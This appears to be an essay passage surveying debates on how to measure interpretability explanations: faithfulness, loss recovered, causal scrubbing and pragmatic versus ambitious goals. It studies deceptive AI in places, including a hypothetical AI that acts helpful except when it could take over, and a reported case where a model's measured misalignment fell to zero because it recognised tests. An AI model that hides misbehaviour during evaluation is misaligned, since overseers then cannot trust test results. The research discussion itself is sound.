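Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define explanatory faithfulness precisely. An explanation must supply an intermediate result for each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that these results match the model's activations over a given dataset. If a network calculated reciprocals in one layer and compared them in the next, an explanation that described only the comparison would not meet this requirement, because it supplies no result for the first layer.

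In a longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. They reason that an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer is therefore probably close to the model's real mechanism. They add the condition that the activations must represent what the explanation says they do, including when researchers intervene on them.

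Matching every layer is a much stricter requirement than matching the final loss, but it doesn't determine what happens inside a layer. Olah's toy transcoder, for example, nearly matched a layer's output while using a different mechanism. The definition also refers to a particular set of data, so an explanation could still fail on other inputs.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious about what experiments can establish. If ablating a circuit changes a model's average performance on some prompts, researchers have learned the effect of that ablation on those prompts, but they have not shown that no other circuit could account for the result. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. They want researchers to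 state which interventions a claim depends on and which rival explanations the evidence cannot rule out.

Reconstruction scores have the same limitation. In the harder of the two artificial tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, although TopK found far more of the true features than the others.

### Inputs that the test leaves out

The explanation of the reciprocal program works for every pair of numbers from 1 to 9, but it fails when one number is positive and the other is negative. For example, 2 is greater than −3, but ½ is not less than −⅓. A perfect score on one set of inputs therefore does not guarantee that the explanation holds on others.

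One critic of loss recovered described a superintelligent AI that behaves like a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. The explanation that it behaves like a helpful assistant would recover 100% of the loss on any test without such a situation. Including a few of these situations might not help much, because rare inputs barely affect an average. If the explanation were wrong on one input in a million and changed the loss there by 10, the average would change by only 0.00001. The critic concluded that researchers could reliably detect such a system with this score only if they explained 100% of the loss on all possible inputs.

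Other researchers replied that a high score could still show progress. Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that predicts text as well as a language model does, so an explanation that people could understand and that recovered most of the loss would be a considerable achievement. For tasks such as sorting, people already know good algorithms, so matching the model's performance proves little. For those tasks, researchers would need something like causal scrubbing to check that the explanation corresponds to the model's parts.

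The same reply applies to the helpful-assistant example, which makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. One researcher argued that people who explained 99.9% of the loss, and confirmed that the explanation matched the model's workings, would probably understand almost everything interesting that training had put in the model. A deceptive AI would probably reason about its situation on many ordinary inputs, so a detailed explanation would have to include that reasoning. The researcher conceded that the missing 0.1% could be decisive and that someone could have planted a backdoor.

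Another suggestion was to use an explanation as an alarm that alerts people whenever the model does something the explanation doesn't cover. The explanation would then not need to describe the dangerous behaviour in advance, but one with many ordinary gaps could set off many false alarms. After the exchange, the critic accepted that loss recovered was useful for tracking progress, and maintained only that it could not provide guarantees.

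Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits in language models identify the computation behind a single token. Even when these methods explain that token well, they don't explain behaviour that develops over a long answer.

### How high a score would be enough

A few months after the causal scrubbing results appeared, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Shlegeris would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. The actual scores showed the explanations were only partly correct, and it was unclear how useful a partly correct explanation would be.

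Shlegeris proposed using loss recovered to search for explanations but judging them by what they allow researchers to do, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Developers already treat language models this way, training them to predict text but judging them largely by whether they write plausible answers.

In the 2023 discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt debated with Neel Nanda how much of a model's performance existing explanations covered. One estimate was that replacing induction heads with code that performs exact induction would recover 10–20% of the loss caused by mean-ablating them. This is lower than the 35% in Redwood's experiment, but the estimate was informal, and the experiment used tokens on which induction was especially likely to help.

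Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying by making the model less likely to repeat certain earlier words. When researchers restricted the head to this behaviour, it kept 77% of its effect on ordinary text. With a more specific explanation, the figure fell to 30–40%.

The sceptics thought that explanations of large models might need to score about 99% on a scale where 0% is the performance of simple word statistics and 100% is that of GPT-4. By their rough calculation, any score below 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, an earlier and weaker model. If so, an explanation that scored 99% would close only half of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

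Nanda suggested measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers. The sceptics replied that this only rescales the same score and still wouldn't show how high the score needs to be. They preferred to compare losses with those of models trained with different amounts of computation, as OpenAI's researchers later did for their GPT-4 autoencoder.

Nanda doubted that explanations needed to reach 99%, and expected models to contain so many small, interacting rules of thumb that few explanations ever would. GPT-4's important advantages might also come from a few places where it was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, rather than a slight improvement everywhere, and researchers could then study those places directly. Nanda added that some of the missing performance might be a side effect of ablation, which can, for example, disturb normalisation. One of the sceptics saw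 no reason to blame the ablations when the explanation itself might be wrong.

The discussion also produced an idea for a more direct test. Researchers would choose a task that a large model does much better than a small one, explain how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. The goal would be to close 80% of the performance gap. Skills both models already had would not count towards the result.

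### Whether completeness is the right goal

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering", partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The team had improved the loss recovered at a given level of sparsity, but did not know how useful the autoencoders would be with an error that was lower but still not zero. It learned more by trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from autoencoder latents would work better on unfamiliar data, which was largely false.

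The team also gave an example of useful partial understanding. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the original result was misleading, even though the researchers did not have a complete account of the model.

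*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay published around the same time by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends full understanding as a goal. It compares less ambitious methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, without knowing why it works or when it will fail again. It also maintains that the field can measure its progress without precisely defining full understanding. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest available tests, so there is plenty of room to improve.

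A commenter on the essay considered full understanding unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can keep in mind. Even answering one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped for at least much more reliable answers than less ambitious methods allow, but became less optimistic because of self-repair and attention heads that work against one another. The commenter still supported most of the research the essay described.

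In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue for judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. They ask how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well its authors have tested whether the action helps. Under this standard, a partial explanation can succeed by ruling out a hypothesis or guiding a repair. It also has to do better than simpler methods, and on a benchmark they cite, prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. But Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone could credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions.

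Practical tests still face the problem of untested inputs. Joshi and colleagues point out that a method can succeed on a chosen task and fail elsewhere. They see causal analysis as a complement to the pragmatic approach because it can specify when success should carry over to new conditions.

ARC still considers full understanding worth pursuing, but thinks researchers have paid too little attention to models that are only slightly complex. The largest model it believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next model it studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. Using the same idea, they designed a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but they could not match most of the trained model's neurons to it.

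Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes an intermediate target for such models. Researchers would estimate a model's loss by reasoning from its weights, without running it on any examples. The estimate should be at least as accurate as testing the model on random examples with the same amount of computation. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to reach this target for the 432-parameter model.

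ARC's larger aim is to predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike those it was trained on, which loss recovered can't do. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director describes two assumptions behind the plan. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which the director thinks is less than 50% likely. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete.
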